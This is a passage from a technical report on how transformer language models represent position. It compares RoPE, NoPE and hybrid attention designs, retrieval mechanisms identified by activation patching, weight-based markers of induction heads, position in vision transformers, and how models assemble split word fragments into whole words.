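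$$R(\alpha) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha \\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha \end{pmatrix}$$

A query $q$ at position $m$ becomes $R(m\theta)\,q$, and a key $k$ at position $n$ becomes $R(n\theta)\,k$, where $\theta$ is a fixed angle. Their score is

$$\big(R(m\theta)\,q\big)^{\top} \big(R(n\theta)\,k\big) = q^{\top} R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\,k$$

The two rotations partly cancel, so the score depends on the distance $n-m$, not on either position alone. For example, take a query and a key of length 1 that point the same way, with $\theta$ = 30 degrees. At positions 5 and 3, RoPE turns them by 150 and 90 degrees, which leaves them 60 degrees apart with a score of cos 60° = 0.5. At positions 105 and 103 they are also 60 degrees apart, so the score is the same.

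Real models split each query and key into many pairs of entries and rotate each pair at its own speed. In the original settings, the fastest pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) found that Google's Gemma 7B uses fast and slow pairs differently. Some of its attention heads (the units that work in parallel within an attention layer) use the fast pairs to attend to the token just before the current one. This works if, before rotation, all keys point the same way and the query points one step of rotation behind them, so that the preceding token is always the best match. Barbero and colleagues prove that NoPE cannot produce such a head.

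The slow pairs turn by only about 6 degrees over 1,000 tokens, so their contribution to the score depends mostly on content. Gemma 7B uses these pairs the most, and this preference should also be detectable in its attention weights. Barbero and colleagues show that, with suitable vectors, the score can peak at any distance, which counters Su and colleagues' earlier argument that RoPE is useful because it makes scores fall with distance.

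### Local and global layers

Full attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, which takes a lot of compute in long texts. Sliding-window attention limits each position to the last $w$ tokens, including itself. Many recent models use these local layers for the most part, but every few layers they include a global layer that can access the whole text. Some of them also handle position differently in the two kinds of layer. In this section, we call those models hybrids.

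Gemma 4 uses ordinary RoPE in its local layers and a reduced version, p-RoPE, in its global ones, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Barbero and colleagues proposed p-RoPE, which leaves the slowest pairs unrotated so that they can match content at any distance. Gemma 4 rotates only a quarter of the pairs in its global layers. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model that goes further and uses no explicit positional signal in its global layers. That model has three local layers for every global one, with a local window of 2,048 tokens.

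Dropping RoPE there improves performance on long texts. Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025), in *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, trained models with 8 billion parameters and tested whether they could find one sentence, the "needle", inserted in a long document. In a model that alternated RoPE and NoPE layers, the RoPE layers gave almost no attention to the needle and concentrated on recent tokens, while the NoPE layers found it. The training objective did not require this difference. When Yang and colleagues also restricted the RoPE layers to a window of 8,192 tokens, the score on documents of 128,000 tokens rose from 8.04 to 9.56, compared with 7.40 for a model with RoPE in every layer. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, also found that removing RoPE from the global layers helped, both within and beyond the training length.

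A global layer without RoPE still gets some information about order. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) traces this information to the local layers. Early in training, a local layer's output is roughly an average over its window. With a window of 64 tokens, the averages at neighboring positions share 63 of their 64 terms, while positions 64 or more apart share none. Nearby vectors are therefore more alike, and in models of up to 350 million parameters the global layers learned to turn this similarity into higher scores for recent tokens. The similarity gives only a rough measure of distance. In an earlier study that Dawes and colleagues summarize, probes could recover absolute position from models with NoPE in every layer but not from hybrids.

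### Three ways to find the right box

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, identify three mechanisms by which language models retrieve one item that goes with another:

- The positional mechanism stores which place on the list the question refers to and retrieves the answer from that place.
- The lexical mechanism stores the item that the question mentions, such as "hat", and retrieves whatever goes with it.
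- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself, and the model follows the pointer to the matching token.

A model that reads from left to right sometimes needs the reflexive mechanism. In "Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?", the answer is "Tim". When the model processes "Tim", it has not yet reached "tea", so it cannot store "tea" at that position for a later lexical match.

All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer, so a researcher can't tell from correct answers which one a model used. Activation patching can distinguish them if the two prompts are designed for it. Suppose the original prompt puts the cup in Box B, the hat in Box C, the key in Box A and the pen in Box D, in that order, and asks where the pen is. The donor prompt begins with the hat in Box A and asks where the hat is. A researcher copies the vector at the end of the donor prompt into the original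 run, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. Each mechanism would then produce a different output.

| Mechanism | What the copied vector carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | first place on the list | B |
| Lexical | "hat" | C |
| Reflexive | pointer to "A" | A |
| None (the copy has no effect) | | D |

An output of A could also mean that the copied vector already contained the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this with donor prompts whose answer did not occur in the original prompt. The model would still output that answer if the vector contained it, but not if the vector contained only a pointer, because the token it pointed to would be missing. The model did not output the missing answer when they copied the vector at their chosen layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later.

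They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of 20 groups. The positional mechanism determined the output at the start and end of a list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20 percent of outputs. Many of the remaining answers came from neighboring places on the list, as if the stored place were blurred. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the mixture with a score for each group $i$,

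$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve, whose width $\sigma$ varies with the place on the list. The other two terms add weight to a single group each. On one task with Gemma 2 2B, the predictions from this formula had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual output probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Position alone, treated as exact, reached 0.44, which is worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50).

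These experiments nearly meet this report's standard for a readable computation, because we can use each mechanism to make a specific prediction about the output. As in the earlier carry example, though, patching a whole vector does not show where in the vector the signal is.

### RoPE models and hybrids compared

All nine of those models apply RoPE the same way in every layer. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, extended the test to 22 instruction-tuned models from eight families, thirteen with uniform RoPE and nine hybrids. They ran 29 retrieval tasks with 20 groups each and 1,000 prompt pairs per task, and counted how many outputs matched the positional (P), lexical (L) and reflexive (R) predictions. Because the last two both depend on content, Enouen and Galhotra call them semantic and summarize each model by the ratio

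$$r_{\text{pos}} = \frac{P}{L + R}$$

The ratio is at least 0.59 in every RoPE model and at most 0.53 in every hybrid. The table shows the extremes and some models in between, with the counts as percentages of all outputs.

| Model | Positional scheme | P | L | R | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | uniform RoPE | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 1.85 |
| Gemma 2 27B | uniform RoPE | 33.0 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 0.98 |
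| Llama 3.1 8B | uniform RoPE | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 0.59 |
| Command R7B | NoPE in global layers | 21.8 | 23.8 | 17.5 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | slower RoPE in global layers | 20.9 | 19.7 | 42.5 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 2B | p-RoPE in global layers | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 0.28 |

Positional retrieval is the most common of the three mechanisms in every RoPE model and in none of the hybrids. But the difference is a matter of degree, since lexical and reflexive retrieval together are more common than positional retrieval in nine of the thirteen RoPE models, and Llama 3.1 8B, which uses RoPE, has nearly the same mixture as Command R7B, a hybrid.

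Models from one family also share training data and methods, so the 22 models are not independent pieces of evidence. If each of the eight families counts once, with four of each kind, a separation this clean would occur by chance one time in 70. The separation holds for the 29 tasks combined, but not for every task. The share of outputs that matched none of the three predictions ranged from 6.5 percent in Gemma 4 12B to 43 percent in Qwen3 1.7B. In Gemma 4 12B, another 40 percent of outputs did not change after patching.

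Comparing model families narrows down the cause a little. Gemma 2 alternates local and global layers but uses the same RoPE in both, and its ratios are between 0.65 and 0.98, so local layers alone don't produce the shift. Gemma 3 also uses RoPE in every layer, but with slower rotations in the global layers, and its ratios are between 0.34 and 0.48. Qwen2.5 uses equally slow rotations in every layer and has some of the highest ratios, so slow rotation alone doesn't produce the shift either. But Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 differ in many other ways, including window size and the proportion of local layers.

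### Removing RoPE from the global layers

In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three matched models with 665 million parameters each, which made a controlled comparison possible. The first uses RoPE and full attention in every layer. The second also uses RoPE in every layer, but every other layer has local attention with a window of 128 tokens. The third is like the second but has no RoPE in its global layers. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens in texts of up to 16,000 tokens, then on 5 billion more in texts of up to 32,000.

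Enouen and Galhotra ran the patching test on all three, with 10,000 prompt pairs per model.

| Model | P | L | R | Ratio at 16,000 | Ratio at 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, RoPE | 17.6 | 56.6 | 1.6 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Local and global, RoPE in both | 19.4 | 46.6 | 2.1 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Local and global, NoPE in global | 10.0 | 68.6 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The percentages are for the models trained at 16,000 tokens. Adding local layers alone did not lower the ratio, but also removing RoPE from the global layers cut it to about half that of the full-attention model at both training lengths.

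However, all the ratios are low. The small RoPE model, at 0.30, would rank below eight of the nine released hybrids. The task probably explains this. The small models were too weak for most of the 29 tasks, so Enouen and Galhotra used only the one with objects and boxes, in a form where the answer always follows the object it goes with. That order favors lexical retrieval, which even the RoPE model used for more than half of its answers. The experiment supports a shift in the mixture of mechanisms but doesn't reproduce the change in the main mechanism seen in the larger models. It also compares only one training run of each design, and earlier experiments on addition found that the random seed can determine what a network learns.

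### Why positional retrieval might weaken

In positional retrieval, the model labels each answer with its place in the list, such as "third", as it reads. Enouen and Galhotra call this label an ordering ID. When it reaches the question, the model computes which place to retrieve from and looks for the matching label. If a design makes these labels harder to form, training should favor the other mechanisms.

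Enouen and Galhotra trained linear probes on the vectors at the 20 box letters to predict each letter's place on the list. Random guessing would be right 5 percent of the time. In the models trained at 16,000 tokens, the probes were 94.8 percent accurate with full attention and RoPE, 91.6 percent with added local layers, and 82.7 percent without RoPE in the global layers. Probes for the object in each box stayed about 99 percent accurate in all three models, so the loss was specific to order.

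Enouen and Galhotra suggest that labels that stay consistent over a whole text are hard to learn in the third model because its layers with RoPE attend only locally, while its layers that attend globally have no explicit positions. By a rough count, though, the 20-item list is only about 140 tokens long, so a window of 128 covers nearly all of it. If this explanation is right, the difficulty must come from the much longer training texts, not from the local layers' limited access during the test. Shorter windows should also strengthen the shift and longer ones weaken it, which they leave for later work.

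The link between the labels and the shift is still only a correlation, because nobody edited the labels in these models. An item's place on the list remains fairly easy to recover in the third model, and in the second model probe accuracy fell slightly while the share of positional retrieval rose. A direct test would be to change an answer's label from "third" to "fourth" and check whether a question about the fourth item now retrieves that answer.

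### Gains and losses on long texts

The shift might explain why hybrids do better on some long-text tasks and worse on others. Enouen and Galhotra tested the three small models on RULER, a set of 13 long-text tasks, and on a task of their own. In their task, a document contains four hidden keys, each with its own number, and the model has to give the number for one of them. Each key is four words joined by hyphens, and the keys can share up to three words. The table gives scores at 16,000 tokens.

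| Task | Full attention, RoPE | Local and global, RoPE in both | Local and global, NoPE in global |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, all 13 tasks | 47.1 | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| Return several values for one key | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |
| Return values for several keys | 35.0 | 38.4 | 85.7 |
| Choose among four keys, no shared words | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| Choose among four keys, two shared words | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |
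| Choose among four keys, three shared words | 70.8 | 60.2 | 52.6 |

The model without RoPE in its global layers is far better at returning everything relevant, but worse at picking one key and rejecting similar ones. Enouen and Galhotra attribute both results to semantic retrieval, which finds matching content well but mixes up similar keys.

The second model complicates this account, because it has about the same mixture of mechanisms as the first but is also worse at choosing among keys. Part of the gap comes from answers that contained none of the four numbers, which were mostly meaningless repetition and made up about half of the second model's errors at 32,000 tokens. When only answers with a competing key's number count as errors, the error rates with two shared words are about 15 percent for the first model, 22 percent for the second and 44 percent for the third.

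The mixture of mechanisms fits most of the scores, but two difficulties remain. Positional retrieval also has to match the question to a key before it can locate the right position, so it isn't obvious why similar keys should disrupt it less. And one of the largest gains from removing RoPE was on a RULER task that also requires choosing among several keys. No experiment has changed the mixture within one model to see whether the scores change too.

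### Carrying findings from one design to another

An account of retrieval based on RoPE models may describe a hybrid model poorly. Among outputs that matched one of the three mechanisms, 65 percent matched positional retrieval in Qwen2.5 72B, compared with 22 percent in Gemma 4 2B. A researcher who learned to read and edit ordering labels in Qwen would probably explain far fewer of Gemma's answers that way, even if the method worked perfectly.

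Hybrids may also be easier to study because long-distance retrieval happens in fewer layers. In every released hybrid with both local and global layers, the layer that Enouen and Galhotra selected for patching was global. Qiao and colleagues trained probes at each layer of smaller hybrids to identify a needle far back in the text, and accuracy rose almost exclusively at global layers in the middle of the network. When they limited the global layers to about 2,048 tokens, the models became much worse at predicting long texts, but the same limit on the other layers made little difference.

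Some other recent models replace the local layers with linear attention or similar recurrent layers, which compress earlier text into a running summary. Moonshot's Kimi K3 combines these layers with global layers that use NoPE. In a preliminary test of three smaller models of this type, Enouen and Galhotra found ratios of 0.59 to 0.72, as in RoPE models. One of them, Granite 4.0-H 1B, had a ratio of 0.60 despite having no RoPE in its global layers, so dropping RoPE there does not always produce a low ratio. In Granite and one of the others, RecurrentGemma 2B, nearly half of the outputs matched none of the three mechanisms.

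## Can positional information be read from weights and features?

A language model uses word order when it continues a phrase that has appeared before. If a text contains "Marta Oduya arrived" and later "Marta" again, the model will probably predict "Oduya". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers do this together (each word here counts as one token):

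- A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from each token to the one before it and copies information forward. The vector at "Oduya" then also records that "Marta" came just before.
- An induction head, in the later layer, attends from the second "Marta" to the position whose record matches "Marta". That position holds "Oduya", so the head raises the score of "Oduya" as the next token.

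Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model the same random token sequence twice, because knowledge of ordinary text doesn't help predict the second copy. An induction head can work by matching content, but a previous-token head needs positional information, so how the previous-token head works depends on the positional scheme.

### Two ways to attend to the previous token

With learned absolute positions, a previous-token head can match the vectors of neighboring positions, for example by giving a high score to the pair of vectors for positions 7 and 6. The next token can get the same score as the previous one, because the model has no access to later tokens anyway.

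RoPE has no such vectors, so the head uses rotation instead, with its query one step behind the keys. ALiBi itself lowers attention scores as distance increases, so queries and keys need little positional structure.

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, looked for signs of these methods in the weights. Leaving out any RoPE rotation, the score between the current vector $x_i$ and an earlier vector $x_j$ is

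$$x_i^{\top} M x_j \quad \text{with } M = W_q^{\top} W_k$$

where $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the learned matrices that produce queries and keys. Li measures how much $M$ turns vectors, as opposed to stretching them, with

$$D = \frac{\sum_r |\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda_r|}{\sum_r |\lambda_r|}$$

The $\lambda_r$ are the eigenvalues of $M$. An eigenvalue is real when the matrix only stretches or flips vectors along a direction, and has an imaginary part when the matrix rotates them within a plane. $D$ is therefore 0 for any symmetric matrix and 1 for a matrix that rotates every vector by 90 degrees. A rotation by 30 degrees has the eigenvalues cos 30° ± $i$ sin 30°, so $D$ = 0.5.

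In each of seven open models, Li took the five heads that attend most strongly to the previous token and ranked them by $D$ among all the model's heads. The table gives their median rank as a percentile, from 0 (least rotation) to 1 (most rotation).

| Model | Positional scheme | Median percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | learned absolute | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned absolute | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned absolute | 0.14 |
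| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE on a quarter of dimensions | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on a quarter of dimensions | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE on all dimensions | 0.79 |

The three RoPE models all rank above the other four, which would happen by chance one time in 35. But two of the three are Pythia models, and counting that family once raises the chance to one in 15. Only one model uses ALiBi, and only one uses full RoPE. The contrast also holds only for the strongest previous-token heads. When Li correlated $D$ with previous-token behavior across all heads, the results no longer separated the schemes.

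Heads rank high because they kept rotation that other heads lost in training, not because training added it. Random matrices of this kind already have a $D$ of about 0.61. Previous-token heads in the RoPE models stay near that value, while the typical head drops to between 0.40 and 0.45.

### Removing the rotation from one head

Under RoPE, each rotating pair of entries contributes

$$a\cos(\theta r) + b\sin(\theta r)$$

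to the score of a token $r$ positions back, where $\theta$ is the pair's speed and $a$ and $b$ depend on the content of the two tokens. A single cosine wave has its peak or its trough at the current token. Adding a sine wave can move the peak one token back. Li deleted the sine part, which the paper calls the rotational phase, from one head at a time in the three RoPE models and measured the loss on an induction task.

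In each model, the most damaging deletion was in one of the two heads that attend most strongly to the previous token. This deletion raised the loss from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410m, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B, and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B. Some copying must have survived in Llama, because a loss of 0.91 means it still gave the right token a typical probability of 40 percent. Li's claim that the deletion eliminates induction is therefore too strong.

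Between 92 and 99 percent of the heads changed the loss by less than 0.01. Even the other strong previous-token heads had almost no effect, perhaps because several of them do the same job. In a similar test on GPT-2, none of Li's weight measures predicted which heads would matter. The weights can thus suggest a head's type, but not whether the model depends on it.

Deleting the sine part tests only the prediction that performance will fall. RoPE would allow a more exact test. Rotating the head's queries as if they were one position earlier should make the head attend two tokens back. The vector at "arrived" would then record "Marta", and the model should predict "arrived" instead of "Oduya" after the second "Marta".

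### Training with the usual solution blocked

Li also trained two-layer models from scratch with a penalty that blocked one part of the usual mechanism. In each sequence, a new random rule determined which symbol usually followed which, so the models could succeed only by induction. Without a penalty, models with learned absolute positions took 600 training steps to learn the task and RoPE models took about 940. The table shows how much longer they took with each penalty, averaged over five seeds.

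| Positional scheme | What the penalty blocked | Training time compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | asymmetry in $M$ | 2.9 times |
| RoPE | asymmetry in $M$ | 1.7 times |
| RoPE | the sine part | 1.4 times |

Every group reached the same final performance and formed strong previous-token and induction heads. When Li blocked the sine part, the models combined cosine waves so that the score still peaked one token back. When Li made $M$ symmetric in the RoPE models, the previous-token head worked through the sine part alone. Such a head has $D$ near 0, so a search for high $D$ values would miss it.

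This is why Li calls the pattern a fingerprint and not a blueprint. A positional scheme makes one solution quicker to find, and that solution leaves a recognizable mark, but the scheme does not force the model to use that solution. Saved checkpoints of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m support this reading. The mark appeared at the same time as the previous-token behavior, and most other heads lost their rotation only afterwards. Before then, the weights did not reliably indicate which head would develop the previous-token behavior.

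The small models with learned absolute positions tended to learn an asymmetric $M$, but in the strongest previous-token heads of GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo, $M$ looks close to symmetric. Li notes that the released models trained on about a thousand times more data. If that explains the difference, the solution a small model learns fastest may not be the one a large model ends up with.

### What fast and slow rotations do

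Barbero and colleagues measured the length of the query and key vectors within each pair in Gemma 7B, since a pair with short vectors can add little to the attention score. They found that the model uses fast pairs for position and slow ones mainly for content. The measurement also helped them find positional heads. In the first layer, two of the sixteen heads stood out for their use of fast pairs. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous one.

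Some heads mix the two uses. One head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. It appears to use fast pairs for the apostrophe and a band of slow pairs for the marker.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, classify attention heads by swapping parts of the input. A positional head keeps attending to the same positions after the swap, while a symbolic head follows the content to its new position. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3 families, slowly rotating pairs were associated with symbolic behavior and moderately fast pairs with positional behavior. Urrutia and colleagues also trained one-head models with a single rotation speed. Models with a slow rotation failed to retrieve the item at a given position, and models with a fast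 one failed to retrieve an item by its content.

The fastest pairs produced almost even attention over the whole text, which seems to conflict with their use in Gemma 7B's previous-token head. This may be partly because Urrutia and colleagues averaged attention over blocks of tokens. The fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens, so averaging over a longer block would hide its pattern.

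Calling the slow pairs "content" pairs is also too simple, because a slow rotation still encodes distance over a long range. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, point out that a pair with speed $\theta$ can order distances unambiguously only up to half a turn, or $\pi/\theta$ tokens. If the relevant information lies within $W$ tokens, they prove that the pair that best separates those distances while covering all of them has the speed

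$$\theta^{*} = \frac{\pi}{W}$$

The rule predicts a rotation speed of $\pi$ radians divided by the range, which is 1.8 degrees per token for a range of 100 tokens. In tests on sequences where related tokens formed blocks of 32 to 2,048, trained models typically used a speed of about 3.02 radians divided by the block length, close to the predicted $\pi$. *AdaRoPE* (2026) reports a similar shift toward slower-rotating pairs of dimensions as the range widened from 1 to 512 tokens.

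The role of a given pair therefore varies between models. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) describes a band of pairs that tracks position across the whole training length. In models trained on 2,048 tokens, these pairs took roughly 2,650 to 4,080 tokens to complete a turn. They were pairs 21 and 22 with RoPE's original settings, and pairs 14 and 15 with slower settings. Removing only these rotations after training helped the model find a single sentence in texts longer than its training texts. According to *LeRoPE* (2026), pairs that rotate even more slowly can lose their rotation after training with little harm to performance.

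Changing the encoding also changes which pairs a model uses. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) tested an alternative to RoPE in a model with 124 million parameters. The model used fast pairs heavily in every layer except the first, and it used pairs of different speeds more evenly than a RoPE model of the same size.

A measure that needs only the weights can narrow the search for induction heads. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, calculates how much RoPE's rotations can change a head's scores relative to its unrotated scores. In four models, the ten strongest induction heads were all among the 7 to 30 percent of heads with the lowest values. Low values fit the task of induction heads, which match content after a previous-token head has supplied the order. But many other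 heads also have low values, so a low value alone doesn't identify an induction head. Bento also stresses that the measure describes what a head can do, not what it does on a given text.

### Stored or rebuilt position in vision transformers

The most direct comparison of where models keep position comes from vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process each patch like a token. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied four models with learned absolute positions and four with RoPE, all using a 14 by 14 grid of patches. In the RoPE models, some pairs of dimensions rotate by a patch's row and others by its column. For their probes, the researchers shuffled the patches but left the positional signal in place, so the picture could not reveal a patch's location.

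In the models with absolute positions, the residual stream contains location information from the start. Mannes and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the vectors entering the third layer, and about 20 of its 3,840 features responded to particular rows or columns. In the main model, setting these features to zero reduced a probe's accuracy at identifying the exact patch from over 99 percent to 23 percent. Removing the same number of random features left it at 99 percent.

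Mannes and colleagues then moved the features' values between patches to test whether the models use them. Values from the same place in another image lowered classification accuracy by at most 0.7 points, while values from a different place in the same image lowered it by 24 to 31 points more. The SAE did not capture everything. When the researchers set the features to zero but added back what the SAE had not reconstructed, the probe recovered to between 57 and 93 percent.

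In the RoPE models, attention builds up location information gradually over the first few layers. Switching off the row rotations reduced the accuracy of a row probe to chance but left a column probe within 7 points of its normal accuracy. Switching off the column rotations did the reverse. Rotations encode only the offset between patches, so the models must get absolute location from something else, mostly the image's border. After four layers, probes identified the row or column correctly for 95 to 100 percent of edge patches but only 14 to 56 percent of interior patches.

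RoPE models can also recover information about location after losing it. Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in the first six layers and kept them on in the later layers. By the last layer, the models had regained 50 to 71 percent of their spatial structure, which is the tendency of nearby patches to have similar vectors. In the models with absolute positions, removing the features at the third layer caused a lasting loss, because no later layer adds position again.

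SAEs were unreliable for editing the RoPE models. In one model, passing the vectors through the SAE without changing any feature raised the score for spatial structure by up to 0.214, out of a maximum of 1. A change that large is hard to separate from the effect of an edit. In two models with absolute positions, the same step changed the score by about 0.06. In another RoPE model, setting 22 features to zero lowered the score only from 0.948 to 0.863, far short of the 30 percent drop that Mannes and colleagues had required in advance. They tried the method on only two RoPE models, so better SAEs might still isolate position under RoPE.

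A ninth model used both schemes. Turning off its rotations slightly improved a probe's accuracy at locating patches after four layers, from 85.1 to 88.6 percent, but reduced the model's classification accuracy from 80.5 to 37.4 percent. Judging by the probe alone, a reader would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't need the rotations.

Most of these models also differ in how they were trained. But two of them, one with absolute positions and one with RoPE, share a training recipe and have almost the same accuracy, and they show the same difference in when location appears. It is less certain how much of this applies to text, where each token can attend only to earlier ones.

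### Where to look under each scheme

Learned absolute positions suit present tools best, because the model adds them to the residual stream, where probes and SAEs operate. Most current language models instead use RoPE in at least some layers. In those layers, the rotation RoPE applies to queries and keys is the best place to intervene. Researchers know its formula and can change it for one head, one layer or one rotation speed without relying on an SAE's approximate reconstruction of the vectors. They still need experiments to learn which heads depend on the rotation. RoPE models also write some positional information into the residual stream, such as labels for an item's place in a list.

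ALiBi's formula should be equally easy to edit, but the evidence about heads under ALiBi comes from BLOOM alone. NoPE layers are the hardest case because they contain no positional signal to switch off. In hybrids, NoPE layers get some information about order from the local layers. Editing the local rotations would change that information but also disturb everything else the local layers do.

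## What happens inside a model when words are split into fragments?

Tokenizers keep common words whole and split rarer ones, often at points unrelated to meaning. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into n, ort, he and astern. None of these fragments means "north" or "east", so the model has to work out the word from the combination, much as a model that reads numbers one digit at a time has to assemble 347. In both cases, the model usually can't finish before the last token.

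Researchers call this assembly detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to work by Elhage and colleagues, who found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" in a model that received it as "Libert" and "arian".

### Where the whole word appears

The first sign that a model is combining fragments into a word is that the fragments become hard to recover. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the token at each position and nearby tokens. At the last fragment of a word, accuracy fell sharply within the early layers, both for that fragment and for the ones before it. Other tokens showed no such drop. The last token of a name such as "Star Wars" behaved the same way, which suggests the models treat some names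 as single units too.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested more directly what replaces the lost fragments. They took the vector at a word's last fragment in Llama-2-7B, inserted it into a new prompt as if it were an ordinary embedding, and asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word up to 64 percent of the time. For 77 percent of words, it succeeded with the vector from at least one layer.

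Kaplan and colleagues also split words that have their own token, for example breaking "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then compared the vector at the last fragment with every embedding in the vocabulary. In layer 15, the closest embedding was the original word's more than 80 percent of the time.

To check whether the model uses the assembled word, the researchers asked it for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. It answered 88 percent correctly. When they removed the few feed-forward outputs that matched the country's name, accuracy fell to 41 percent, compared with 74 percent after removing the same number at random. The gap between 41 and 74 percent is good evidence that the model relies on the assembled name to answer.

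### How two fragments become one word

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to find which parts of Llama-2-7B assemble fragments into words. They also split words that have their own token. For each split, they measured the cosine similarity, in the second-to-last layer, between the vector at the last fragment and the vector for the unsplit word. A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

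This similarity predicts whether splitting a word will change the model's prediction. For the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's most likely next token matched the one for the unsplit word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the lowest fifth. For example, when "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted continuations such as "technology". When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

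Busigin and Pinter then paired successful splits with failed ones that shared a fragment. The model assembles "poor" well from "po" and "or", but assembles "error" badly from "err" and "or". Because the last fragment is the same, any difference there must come from what attention brings in from the first. They copied one component's output from the "poor" run into the "error" run and measured how close the result came to the vector for "poor". With $c$ as the similarity to that vector, the score is

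$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

The similarity averaged about 0.43 in the failed run and 0.95 in the successful one. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0) closed 53 percent of the gap, raising the similarity to about 0.71. In a control with ordinary pairs of words, such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same step had about an eighth of the effect.

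When the two words instead shared their first fragment, as "folder" ("fo" + "lder") and "food" ("fo" + "od") do, copying the attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output of layer 1 closed 53 percent. So attention carries information about the earlier fragment to the last position, where the feed-forward network combines it with the fragment already there.

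Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward step as retrieving a word from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter reject a discrete lookup because the similarity rose smoothly as they scaled the feed-forward output from zero to its normal strength. This is weak evidence against a lookup, since scaling up a vector gradually would have a gradual effect even if the model had retrieved that vector all at once.

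The two studies also point to different layers, but these results need not conflict because the studies measured different things. Busigin and Pinter place the main step in layer 1. They used patching, which detects when the information that determines the word has arrived, even if later layers still have to process it. Kaplan and colleagues used decoding, which succeeds only once the vector resembles a finished word. They could usually decode a word only after three to five layers, and sometimes only after fifteen.

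Words split into more fragments need more layers. In Llama-2-7B, copying the full vector at the last fragment closed 80 percent of the gap by layer 2 for two-fragment words and by layer 6 for six-fragment words. The middle fragments pass information along, each at a slightly later layer than the one before.

The positional scheme also matters. Among twelve models, those with RoPE reached the 80 percent mark within one to five layers and those with learned absolute positions within five to ten. The two groups don't overlap, even though model size, tokenizer and training data vary within each. BLOOM, the only ALiBi model, fell between them. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but haven't tested, that a RoPE head can pick out the preceding token in one step, while a model with absolute positions first has to compute which token that is.

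All of these patching results come from words that have their own token, because the method needs an unsplit version for comparison. The rare words and names that tokenizers actually split have no unsplit version.

### Arabic words in a five-language model

A model has to piece together more fragments per word in some languages than in others. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90 percent of the text. They trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of all five languages, yet it split Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average and English words into 1.53. By their count, 89 percent of the Arabic fragments carried no meaning, compared with 58 percent of the English ones. The tokenizer split the Arabic for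 "the radar", *al-radar*, into al-r, ad and ar, joining the article to the first letter of the noun.

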